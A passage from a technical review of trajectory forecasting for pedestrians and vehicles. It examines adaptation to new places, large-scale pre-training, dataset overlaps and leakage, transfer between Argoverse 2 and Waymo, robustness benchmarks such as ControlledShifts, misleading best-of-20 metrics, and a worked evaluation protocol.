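Real future paths helped most where the two scenes differed most. For a model moved from ETH to HOTEL, the error was 2.75 metres without adaptation, 1.04 with self-training and 0.17 with real future paths. Part of this advantage may come from knowledge of the place, since the extra paths and the test paths are from the same recording. That knowledge is useful to a robot that stays there, but not to one that moves elsewhere. On five of these tasks, however, Xu and colleagues had found that simply pooling complete target paths with the source data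 helped less than aligning unlabelled ones. So complete paths help more than unlabelled ones only if the training makes good use of them.

Rows from different studies are hard to compare. For *Social-STGCNN* on these 20 tasks, Xu and colleagues report an average ADE of 1.22, Huang and colleagues 0.89 and Jiang and colleagues 0.73. The same forecaster's error thus differs by up to 0.49 metres between teams, which is more than any method in the table reduces it. Jiang and colleagues also report 0.66 for T-GNN, whose inventors reported 0.96. Only the two SGNet rows come from the same set-up, and complete paths do clearly better there.

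Evidence on adapting with only a few real paths is less clear. Ivanovic and colleagues (2022) use meta-learning to train a forecaster so that its last layer adapts quickly. Huang and colleagues and Poibrenski and colleagues both quote an average ADE of 0.52 for this method. On the move from ETH to HOTEL, its error was 0.33, compared with 1.04 for self-training. Poibrenski and colleagues attribute the low error to a small set of target paths, but Huang and colleagues say the tested version had not seen the target's true futures.

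### Pre-training on many datasets

Another strategy is to train on so many places that few remain unfamiliar. In *OmniTraj*, Gao, Luan and colleagues (2025) assembled 859 hours of human motion from 12 datasets. They trained on ten and kept the Stanford Drone Dataset and TrajNet++ (a collection of real and simulated pedestrian tracks) for testing. Of the roughly 800 hours of training data, 570 came from Waymo's driving recordings and 150 from professional basketball.

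These datasets differ in frame rate, the number of positions recorded per second. A movement of 0.5 metres between consecutive positions means a speed of 1.25 metres per second at 2.5 positions per second, and twice that speed at five. OmniTraj therefore receives the frame rate as an input. A small network turns it into a vector, which the model adds to its features.

Without any training on the test datasets, OmniTraj had an ADE of 1.01 on TrajNet++ and 0.93 on the Stanford Drone Dataset. Multi-Transmotion, an earlier pre-trained model that assumes a fixed frame rate, had ADEs of 3.40 and 3.58. OmniTraj also did better after training on two examples from the target dataset than Multi-Transmotion did after 200. Pre-training on body poses as well as tracks helped considerably. A version pre-trained only on tracks had errors of 1.57 and 1.91.

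The reduction of more than 70 percent is impressive only relative to a weak competing method. Gao and colleagues don't compare these results with the constant velocity model, which adapts to a new speed or frame rate automatically. The time format was also less new than the paper suggests, because two of the pre-training datasets use the same format as TrajNet++, with 2.5 positions per second, 9 observed positions and 12 predicted ones.

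A separate experiment on basketball data isolates the effect of frame rate. Gao and colleagues trained on 5 and 2.5 positions per second and tested on 1 position per second. Adding the frame rate as an input lowered the best-of-20 ADE from 1.87 to 1.18 metres. Every version was trained and tested on the same sport, so the result doesn't show whether the input helps in new places. Huang and colleagues handled a change of frame rate without this input by having *Trajectron++* correct a constant velocity path. When they trained it on nuScenes (two positions per second) and tested it on the driving dataset Lyft (ten per second), this lowered its single-prediction ADE from 85 to 26 metres, which is still too large an error to be useful for driving.

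OmniTraj reached its best-known benchmark figure, a best-of-20 ADE of 0.21 on ETH-UCY, after further training on ETH-UCY, so the figure isn't a zero-shot result. Three earlier forecasters in the same comparison also reach 0.21. Once a model has trained on ETH-UCY, hundreds of hours of other data make no visible difference to its average score there.

*Schrödinger's Cat* (2026) reports zero-shot scores on ETH-UCY for its model GARFIELD, which takes video frames as input and represents how the elements of a scene could move. The model was not trained for prediction, and its ADE ranges from 0.41 to 1.09 over the five scenes, with an average of 0.67. The paper describes this as comparable with *Social LSTM*. The average is worse than the 0.52 that Uhlemann and colleagues measured for the constant velocity model. GARFIELD's main version was trained on an in-house dataset, so outsiders cannot check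 whether its training data included the ETH-UCY videos, which have been public for well over a decade.

Westny and colleagues found that the pedestrian datasets differed greatly from nearly all the others in their learned description of motion. The partial exceptions were uniD and View-of-Delft, two traffic datasets with many pedestrians. When the researchers pre-trained on various sources and then trained further on Argoverse, the sources most similar to Argoverse generally gave the best results. For a pedestrian forecaster, a few hours of data from a busy campus might therefore be more useful than hundreds of hours of driving data. However, Gao and colleagues found that OmniTraj kept improving as they added more of their mixed data.

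### Learning from faulty tracks

A robot that adapts while it works has no annotator to check its training data. Whenever its tracker switches the identities of two pedestrians, the network can learn a sharp turn that nobody made. With only a hundred or so examples, a few such false paths can make up a noticeable share of the data.

Missing tracks can mislead a forecaster as much as wrong ones. A complete example has 20 positions and lasts 7.6 seconds. Suppose a robot's camera covers 8 metres of pavement. Someone walking at 1 metre per second covers 7.6 metres in that time and stays in view, but someone walking at 1.3 metres per second covers 9.9 metres and leaves before the example is complete. If the robot trains only on complete examples, it will learn that people there walk slowly. It can avoid this by also training on tracks with shorter futures.

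Liu and colleagues show that an unsuitable reference recording can mislead an adapted forecaster. Their method can refine a finished forecast by feeding the predicted path into the style encoder and adjusting the internal features until the path's style matches that of the reference. A reference from the right crowd moved the forecast towards the true path, but one from a crowd that kept less distance moved it towards the wrong style.

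### Forgetting earlier places

Adapting a network to one place can also undo what it learned in another. Westny and colleagues tested this by training a forecaster on one dataset, training it further on a second, and testing it again on the first. Across 20 pairs of traffic datasets, performance on the first dataset tended to drop more when the two datasets differed more, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 0.40 to 0.91, because there were so few pairs.

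Huang and colleagues saw something similar with pedestrians. A network trained only on artificial straight-line tracks had an average ADE of 0.47 on the 20 tasks. Further training on one real scene raised its error in the other scenes to 0.52. They suggest that the network lost the general rule as it overfitted to that scene.

Forgetting matters more for a delivery robot that may cross a campus, a shopping street and a station on the same day than for a robot that stays in one corridor. One way to reduce forgetting is to keep old examples in the training mix, as Poibrenski and colleagues do with their source scene. With the design of Liu and colleagues, a robot could instead leave the shared parts of the network frozen and store a separate style modulator for each place. It would then have to identify both the place and the crowd, since people on the same street can move at very different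 speeds, as they do in ZARA1 and ZARA2.

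## Test designs that separate robustness from memorised cues

Every robustness test keeps something out of training, such as a place or a crowd density, and then measures the forecaster's error on it. A good score is evidence only about what the researchers kept out. A false cue that holds in both the training and test data will still help the forecaster predict, so the test can't expose it.

| Test design | What a good score rules out | What it leaves possible |
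|---|---|---|
| Random split within a scene | Memorising individual tracks, if nobody appears in both parts | Reliance on that scene's doors, directions and pace |
| Leave-one-out | Reliance on habits that fail in the held-out scene | Reliance on habits that all the scenes share |
| Single-source transfer | Reliance on habits that differ between two particular places | Reliance on what those two places have in common |
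| Cross-dataset test | Reliance on one team's cameras and data preparation | A low error because the new data are easier |
| Controlled change to one factor | Reliance on that factor | Reliance on other false cues, or blindness to real ones |
| Counterfactual pair with a known true path | Ignoring a real cause, or reacting to a false one | Having learned only the simulator's rules |

### Random splits and near-copies

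Random splits are the easiest to get wrong, because researchers usually cut tracks into overlapping examples. Uhlemann and colleagues cut their million pedestrian samples from Argoverse 2 with a 7-second window that moves half a second at a time. If a random split assigned such samples individually, most test samples would have a near-copy in the training set, and a network could score well by memorising those copies.

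Assigning each recording as a whole to one side prevents this, but the forecaster can still learn habits specific to that place.

### Why leave-one-out on ETH-UCY is weak evidence

Leave-one-out tests do better, but the five scenes in ETH-UCY cover only four places, because ZARA1 and ZARA2 come from the same camera, as *Transformer Networks for Trajectory Forecasting* (2020) notes. If two forecasters are equally good, the newer one still has a 1 in 16 chance of winning in all four places. The five tests also aren't independent, since any two share three training scenes.

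Researchers have also used the same test scenes for years. *MGF* (2024) lists best-of-20 results for eleven forecasters, and the average ADE falls from 0.61 metres for *Social GAN* to 0.21 for the two best. Some of that is real progress, but each team sees the test scores of earlier models, and often of its own variants, before it decides what to publish. If a team tries 20 equally good variants, and chance moves their average ADE with a standard deviation of 0.01 metres, the best will look about 0.019 metres better than it is. That is nearly the whole difference between AgentFormer, at 0.23, and the two best models in the list.

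The test also varies between papers. According to *MGF*, two common versions of the ETH scene have 5,492 and 8,908 frames because of the accelerated video. One forecaster was trained on fewer scenes than usual, and another was evaluated with part of the test scene set aside for validation. *Joint Metrics Matter* (2023) reports retraining an earlier method because that method's results came from a different ETH sampling rate and a slightly different HOTEL split.

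A programming error in early code for *Trajectron++* gave the network information about the future, because the code estimated velocity at each moment from the positions before and after it. *MGF* reports that correcting the error usually makes the scores significantly worse, and that several later studies built on the faulty code. A leave-one-out test can't catch this kind of leak, because the future positions are present in the test scene too.

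Chance differences between training runs add uncertainty. Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025), in *STEP*, measured them for vehicle forecasters on Argoverse 2. They divided the data at random into nine parts and trained each of four models nine times, testing on a different part each time. On the official test set, FJMP had looked best at predicting all the road users in a scene together. Over the nine runs, its results ranged from better than Wayformer's to worse. AutoBots' results also varied widely, while Wayformer's hardly varied. Each run changed both the data and the random seed, but Wayformer used the same nine splits, so the splits alone can't explain the variation in FJMP's and AutoBots' results.

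The variation between seeds depends on the model. *TrajFlow* reports results from five seeds per model on nuScenes, where the spread in ADE was about 1 percent for *Trajectron++* and 9 percent for PECNet. For the pedestrian forecaster trained with an invariance penalty, the spread on HOTEL was about 0.05 metres. Many papers claim an improvement based on a smaller difference than that from a single run.

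### Whether the Stanford Drone split holds out whole places

The Stanford Drone Dataset is larger, and its page at Stanford lists eight scenes, with between 4 and 15 videos of each. Researchers often treat its test scenes as unfamiliar places. *Trajectory Forecasts in Unknown Environments Conditioned on Grid-Based Plans* (2020) tests on "unknown scenes" using the standard split from the TrajNet benchmark, but the 60 "scenes" it describes are videos. *Supplementary Materials for MUSE-VAE* (2022) gives the number of scenes as 20.

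In *The Stanford Drone Dataset is More Complex than We Think*, Andle, Soucy and colleagues (2022) worked out how the dataset's videos relate to one another. At one of the eight locations, all the videos cover the same ground, and at the other seven, some of them overlap. Some videos are pieces of a single larger recording. The four videos of the Coupa location were recorded at the same time, and the same four pedestrians appear in all of them. If one of these videos were in the training set and another in the test set, the forecaster would be tested on walks it had already trained on.

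Andle and colleagues say the TrajNet split accounts for such overlaps "for the most part", so this usual split doesn't guarantee that every test place is new. A good score on it mainly shows that a forecaster can handle new videos. The split used in *MSN* (2021), with 36 videos for training, 12 for validation and 12 for testing, doesn't guarantee new places either. A stricter test would hold out every video of a place, such as all nine videos of Gates. Even then, the training and test places would be on the same campus.

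### Transfer to another dataset

Training on one scene and testing on another, as in the 20 ETH-UCY transfer tasks, can't separate the effect of a change of place from the effect of scarce training data. Larger datasets reduce that problem, but using them also changes the camera, the annotators and the software.

Andle and colleagues trained two forecasters on the Stanford Drone Dataset and tested them on inD, a set of drone recordings of German road junctions. For pedestrians, PECNet's ADE was 7.16 pixels, only slightly worse than the 6.74 it reached when trained on inD. For cars, its ADE was 65.4 pixels when trained on the Stanford data and 19.4 when trained on inD. Few cars drive through the Stanford recordings, and many of those present are parked, so PECNet had little chance to learn how cars move.

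Data preparation affected PECNet's pedestrian forecasts more than training and testing in different countries did. The Stanford files contain coordinates marked "lost" for people outside the picture, who often appear to stand still at its edge. Leaving those points in the training data raised the error from 7.16 to 7.77 pixels. The change of country had a much larger effect on Y-Net, which uses a map of the scene. Its pedestrian error was 7.49 pixels after training on the Stanford data and 3.48 after training on inD.

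A test with a car's own sensors is harder still. *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* tested four networks, trained on ETH-UCY or the Stanford data, on just over four hours of recordings from a car in Tartu, Estonia. With a single prediction, the constant velocity model had an average error of 1.61 metres and the networks had errors of 1.75 to 2.59 metres. Good scores on the usual benchmarks did not carry over to that car, but the test combined a new city with noisy tracks, so the result doesn't show which of the two made the networks less accurate.

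### Argoverse 2 and Waymo in both directions

Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, tested transfer between the Argoverse 2 and Waymo driving datasets in both directions. They first set both to 5 seconds of observation and 4.1 seconds of prediction, and removed map details that only one dataset had. This left about 200,000 training examples in Argoverse 2 and 472,000 in Waymo.

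One study compared two leading forecasters, QCNet and Forecast-MAE, with its own much smaller model, EP. EP describes paths and lanes as polynomials, smooth curves with a few coefficients, so it has less freedom to fit noise. A version of it, EP-Q, trains on the future paths of all road users in a scene, not only the designated one.

Yao and colleagues expected models trained on the larger dataset to generalise better, but the increases in error mostly suggested the opposite. When they trained EP-Q on Argoverse 2 and tested it on Waymo, its single-guess ADE was 0.02 metres lower than on Argoverse 2. When they trained it on Waymo and tested it on Argoverse 2, its error rose by 0.64 metres, or 78 percent. Adding these changes to EP-Q's errors on familiar data gives its error for all four combinations of training and test dataset.

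| EP-Q trained on | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 | 1.16 | 1.14 |
| Waymo | 1.46 | 0.82 |

Yao and colleagues compare figures along each row, which changes the test for a given model, whereas comparing down each column changes the training data for a given test. Training on the other dataset raises the error by 0.30 metres on Argoverse 2 and 0.32 metres on Waymo, so the two directions are about equally bad by this measure. The rows differ greatly because Argoverse 2 is the harder test for EP-Q, even when the model is trained on Argoverse 2.

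For Forecast-MAE, error increased by nearly the same amount in both directions. Comparing models on the same test set favours training on Waymo by about 0.2 metres, so the larger dataset was not clearly worse for training. The comparison is imperfect because the model trained and tested on Waymo had more than twice as much training data as the one trained and tested on Argoverse 2.

Yao and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the asymmetry without confirming either. Waymo's creators chose moments when a road user was about to begin a difficult manoeuvre after 1.1 seconds. With 5 seconds of observation, that manoeuvre may already be over, and the remaining motion was indeed closer to constant velocity. Argoverse 2 also has noisier tracks, so a model trained on Waymo receives noisier input there than it has learned to handle.

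The ranking of the models also changed. After training on Waymo, QCNet had a slightly lower best-of-six ADE than EP-Q on Waymo (0.34 against 0.36 metres) but a higher one on Argoverse 2 (0.70 against 0.61). QCNet was at a disadvantage because the researchers had to limit the number of road users and map elements it received so that the model would fit in memory.

Schumann and colleagues found a similar change in ranking when they moved vehicle models from Argoverse 2 to rounD, a set of German roundabout recordings. Without training on rounD, ADAPT had the lowest best-of-six ADE, at 3.06 metres against 3.21 for Wayformer. After training on rounD alone, Wayformer had the lowest, at 1.36 metres against 1.74 for ADAPT. The rounD test set was a random part of the data, so the training set probably included the same roundabouts.

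### ControlledShifts

Moves between datasets change many things at once. An alternative is to sort the scenes of one dataset by a chosen property and hold out the extreme ones. *Improving the Generalizability of Trajectory Prediction Models with Frenet-Based Domain Normalization* (2023) did this with road shape, training on seven groups of Argoverse scenes and testing on three others, where well-trained models did worse. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, turned the idea into a general method with three versions, all made from the same 45,000 or so Waymo scenes:

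- **BackgroundAgents** holds out the 15 percent of scenes with the most road users that people had labelled as irrelevant to the recording car, and deletes those road users from the test input.
- **EgoSafeShift** holds out the 15 percent with the highest safety score, where other road users are most likely to get in the car's way.
- **Environments** turns each road map into a graph, groups similar graphs and holds out the most distinct groups. These turned out to be mainly long, straight roads with few crossings.

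Navarro and colleagues define robustness by two scores. Both compare a forecaster's error $m$ with a reference error $m^{\text{ref}}$, on familiar scenes and on held-out ones:

$$r = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}} \sqrt{\frac{m^{\text{ref}}_{\text{seen}}}{m_{\text{seen}}}\cdot\frac{m^{\text{ref}}_{\text{unseen}}}{m_{\text{unseen}}}}\,.$$

The set $\mathcal{M}$ contains five measures: three kinds of displacement error, the miss rate and the collision rate. The quality score is calculated relative to a small "naive" network that receives only the car's own past, and the stability score relative to the same forecaster trained and tested on a random split. Both scores are averaged over the three shifts, and higher is better.

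The table gives these averages, the average best-of-six FDE on held-out scenes, and the rise in FDE from familiar to held-out scenes.

| Forecaster | Quality | Stability | Held-out FDE (m) | Rise, BackgroundAgents | Rise, EgoSafeShift | Rise, Environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 | 2.7 | 21% | 11% | 8% |
| AutoBots | 2.28 | 0.84 | 3.4 | 27% | 21% | 37% |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 | 3.6 | 21% | 11% | 8% |
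| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 | 4.7 | 23% | 8% | 17% |
| Naive network | 1.00 | 1.03 | 10.6 | 12% | 3% | −5% |

The two rankings are almost opposites. The naive network is the most stable of the five, but its predicted final position is off by more than 10 metres. A forecaster that is always poor has little accuracy to lose, so a small drop can't be interpreted without the error itself. AutoBots has the largest drops, but its FDE in held-out scenes is lower than that of three of the other four.

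Stability can also understate a drop in accuracy, because its formula multiplies the ratios for familiar and held-out scenes, and a gain on one can offset a loss on the other. SceneTransformer scores 1.02 on EgoSafeShift, which suggests no loss, but its FDE is 8 percent higher on held-out scenes than on familiar ones. Removing the most dangerous scenes had made the familiar part easier.

For BackgroundAgents, the researchers selected unusual scenes and also deleted road users from them, so either change could raise the error. The selection alone raises the naive network's FDE by 12 percent, since that network receives no information about other road users and the deletion can't affect it. The increases of 21 to 27 percent for the other models therefore probably include some effect of harder scenes. Testing on the same scenes before the deletion would separate the two effects.

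Wayformer ranks first on the quality score, but its predictions collided with other road users more often than the naive network's did on all three sets of held-out scenes. A prediction counts as a collision if it comes within 25 centimetres of another road user's true path. Three of the five measures in the score are displacement errors, so the score gives accuracy more weight than safety.

Each model had only one training run per shift. The naive network's results suggest that the shifts don't explain all the differences, although Navarro and colleagues attribute them all to the shifts. Its FDE is about 10.6 metres on the random split, but on Environments it is 8.0 metres on familiar scenes and 7.7 on held-out ones. Both parts come from the same 45,000 scenes, so an equally good network couldn't have a much lower error on both. Either that training run went unusually well or the different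 mix of scenes helped. Wayformer's errors, in contrast, were higher on both parts than on the random split. With effects of this size, a difference of a few hundredths in stability can't establish a ranking.

ControlledShifts covers only driving. A pedestrian version would need little more than a new sorting rule, such as walking speed or the number of people within two metres.

### Changing the input and changing the cause

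Hagenus and colleagues distinguish tests on selected parts of the data from tests on altered data. Selected scenes are real, but they differ in many ways at once. Altering a scene can change just one thing, such as the extra reading in the noise-level cue test, but it is hard to know where the person would have walked in the altered scene.

Testing a forecaster by altering its input requires knowing what path the person would take after the change. This is easy when the alteration can't affect the person, such as a change in the tracker's settings, because the true path stays the same. However, a forecaster that ignores its surroundings passes every such test, so a control has to change something that does matter to the person, such as whether someone is blocking the way. So far, only simulated pairs of scenes, with and without the change, supply the true path for that control.

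### How twenty guesses can hide a failure

A well-designed test can still mislead if it uses the wrong measure of error. In an invented example, people walk towards a fork where nine in ten go straight on and the rest end up 4 metres to the left. An informed forecaster has learned these proportions, so it places 18 of its 20 guesses near the straight endpoint and 2 near the left one. Each guess is off by 0.3 metres, towards the other endpoint. An uninformed forecaster ignores what it observes and spaces its 20 guesses evenly, 0.4 metres apart, from 3.8 metres right of the straight endpoint to 3.8 metres left of it.

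The table shows scores for the predicted final positions at this fork and at a new one where half the people turn left. The last row is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the share of a forecaster's guesses within half a metre of the true final position. Lower scores are better in every row.

| Measure | Informed, first fork | Uninformed, first fork | Informed, new fork | Uninformed, new fork |
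|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-20 (m) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Average over all guesses (m) | 0.91 | 2.20 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Average of $-\ln p$ | 0.33 | 2.37 | 1.20 | 2.65 |

The uninformed forecaster has the better best-of-20 score at both forks. Neither forecaster's score changes at the new fork, although the informed forecaster now predicts far too few turns. Reporting only best-of-20 would therefore make both forecasters look perfectly robust.

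Something similar happens with real forecasters. *MGF* describes a common step in which a network draws many paths, for example 500, and a clustering algorithm reduces them to 20 well-separated ones. For one version of its model, this step lowered the ADE on ETH-UCY from 0.33 to 0.29 metres, although the network had learned nothing more about pedestrians. In the Tartu test, GATraj's error fell from 1.87 metres with one guess to 0.92 with the best of ten. With ten guesses, all three networks that could produce them in time had lower errors than the constant velocity model, which had one guess. The Tartu paper also cites a mathematical proof that the best strategy under this kind of scoring is to spread guesses in proportion to the square root of the true probability density. For a bell curve, the guesses would be spread about 1.4 times as widely as people's real positions.

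### Likelihood, joint errors and collisions

Likelihood measures how much probability a forecaster gave to what really happened. For models that only produce samples, the MUSE-VAE supplement describes a common estimate, which places a small bell curve on each of the $K$ predicted positions:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{12}\sum_{k=1}^{12}\ln\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathcal{N}\big(p^{t+k};\,\hat p_i^{\,t+k},\,h^2 I\big)\right).$$

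Here $h$ is the width of the bell curves. Guesses in the wrong place now count against the forecaster because they use up probability. But a few outcomes that a model considered nearly impossible can dominate the average. In the nuScenes test reported in *TrajFlow*, the value was about 670,000 for PECNet and 10 for Trajectron++, although their ADEs differed only by a factor of 14. Likelihood is best reported together with the single-guess error.

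Joint errors test whether predictions for several people fit together. For example, two people reach a narrow door, and one goes first while the other waits. A forecaster makes two predictions, one in which both go first and one in which both wait. Ordinary best-of-two scoring uses the better prediction for each person separately, so the error is zero. A joint error uses the same prediction for both people, so it is large because one of them is always wrong. Choosing between individual and joint errors can change which model looks best. In one comparison by Schumann and colleagues, ADAPT had a lower individual ADE than FJMP (0.73 against 0.77 metres) but a higher joint ADE (1.75 against 1.62 metres).

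Collision counts come closest to what a planner needs. They can include collisions with other people or with walls. For walls, the MUSE-VAE supplement defines a score as the share of predicted paths that never enter an obstacle. This score depends on the accuracy of the map. In the maps commonly used for the Stanford Drone Dataset, some recorded pedestrians walk across areas labelled as trees or structures, so even a perfect forecast could be counted as a collision.

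### A worked protocol for a pedestrian forecaster

Suppose a team wants to show that its new network works in unfamiliar places and responds to the right neighbours. ETH-UCY and the Stanford Drone Dataset together cover twelve places, if the two ZARA recordings count as one. The team corrects the ETH frame rate, removes points marked "lost", uses 0.4-second steps throughout and scores only tracks with all 20 positions. Because the Stanford tracks are in pixels, the team also has to measure a scale for each video.

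It then holds out every video from six of the places. It uses the other six to design the network and choose all the settings, leaving out one place at a time. Nobody looks at results from the held-out places until the design is final.

The baselines are the constant velocity model, a straight line fitted to all eight observed positions, the same network with ordinary training, and the same network without neighbours. If the network has an extra input, such as a noise reading, another baseline leaves it out. The team also trains a local version of the network on the first half of the recordings from each locked place. All models are tested on the second half. The cost of unfamiliarity is then

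$$C = E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{local}},$$

where $E_{\text{new}}$ is the error of the network that has never seen the place and $E_{\text{local}}$ is the error of the local version on the same tracks. Both face the same test, so a place with slow walkers can't make the network look robust. The local version may have too little data to be a good reference in the smallest places, and the team should report how many tracks it had.

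Next, the team changes one factor at a time. It rotates whole scenes, which should rotate the forecasts and change nothing else. Separately, it adds jitter to the observed positions and rescales any noise reading. In simulated pairs, it removes a bystander who has no effect on the target pedestrian. As a control, it removes a person who blocks the target's way, which changes the target's true path by 0.75 metres on average.

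The test repeats every experiment with at least five random seeds. It reports the average displacement error (ADE) of a single prediction first, then likelihood and collisions. The results below are invented and are averages over the seeds, in metres.

| Model | ADE, familiar places | ADE, locked places | Local version, locked places | Forecast change, bystander removed | Forecast change, blocker removed |
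|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| Network A | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Network B | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.65 |

The constant velocity model has the smallest drop in accuracy and never reacts to a bystander, but it doesn't react to the blocker either. Network A has the lowest error in familiar places, but it has higher error than the constant velocity model in the locked places and reacts to bystanders. Only Network B's results would count as robustness. In the locked places, its error is lower than the constant velocity model's and close to that of a network trained there. Its forecasts also change when the cause changes and hardly change otherwise. The team still has to check that they change in the right direction, by comparing the predicted and true paths in each pair.

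For a claim about new places, the sample is the six locked places rather than the thousands of tracks. If Network B and the constant velocity model were equally good, Network B would win in all six places one time in 64, and in at least five of them about one time in nine. The team should require a win in all six, by more than the spread between seeds, before it claims an advantage. Even then, the claim would apply only to places like these, since eight of the twelve are on one campus. To claim that the network works in railway stations, the team would have to include some stations among the locked places.
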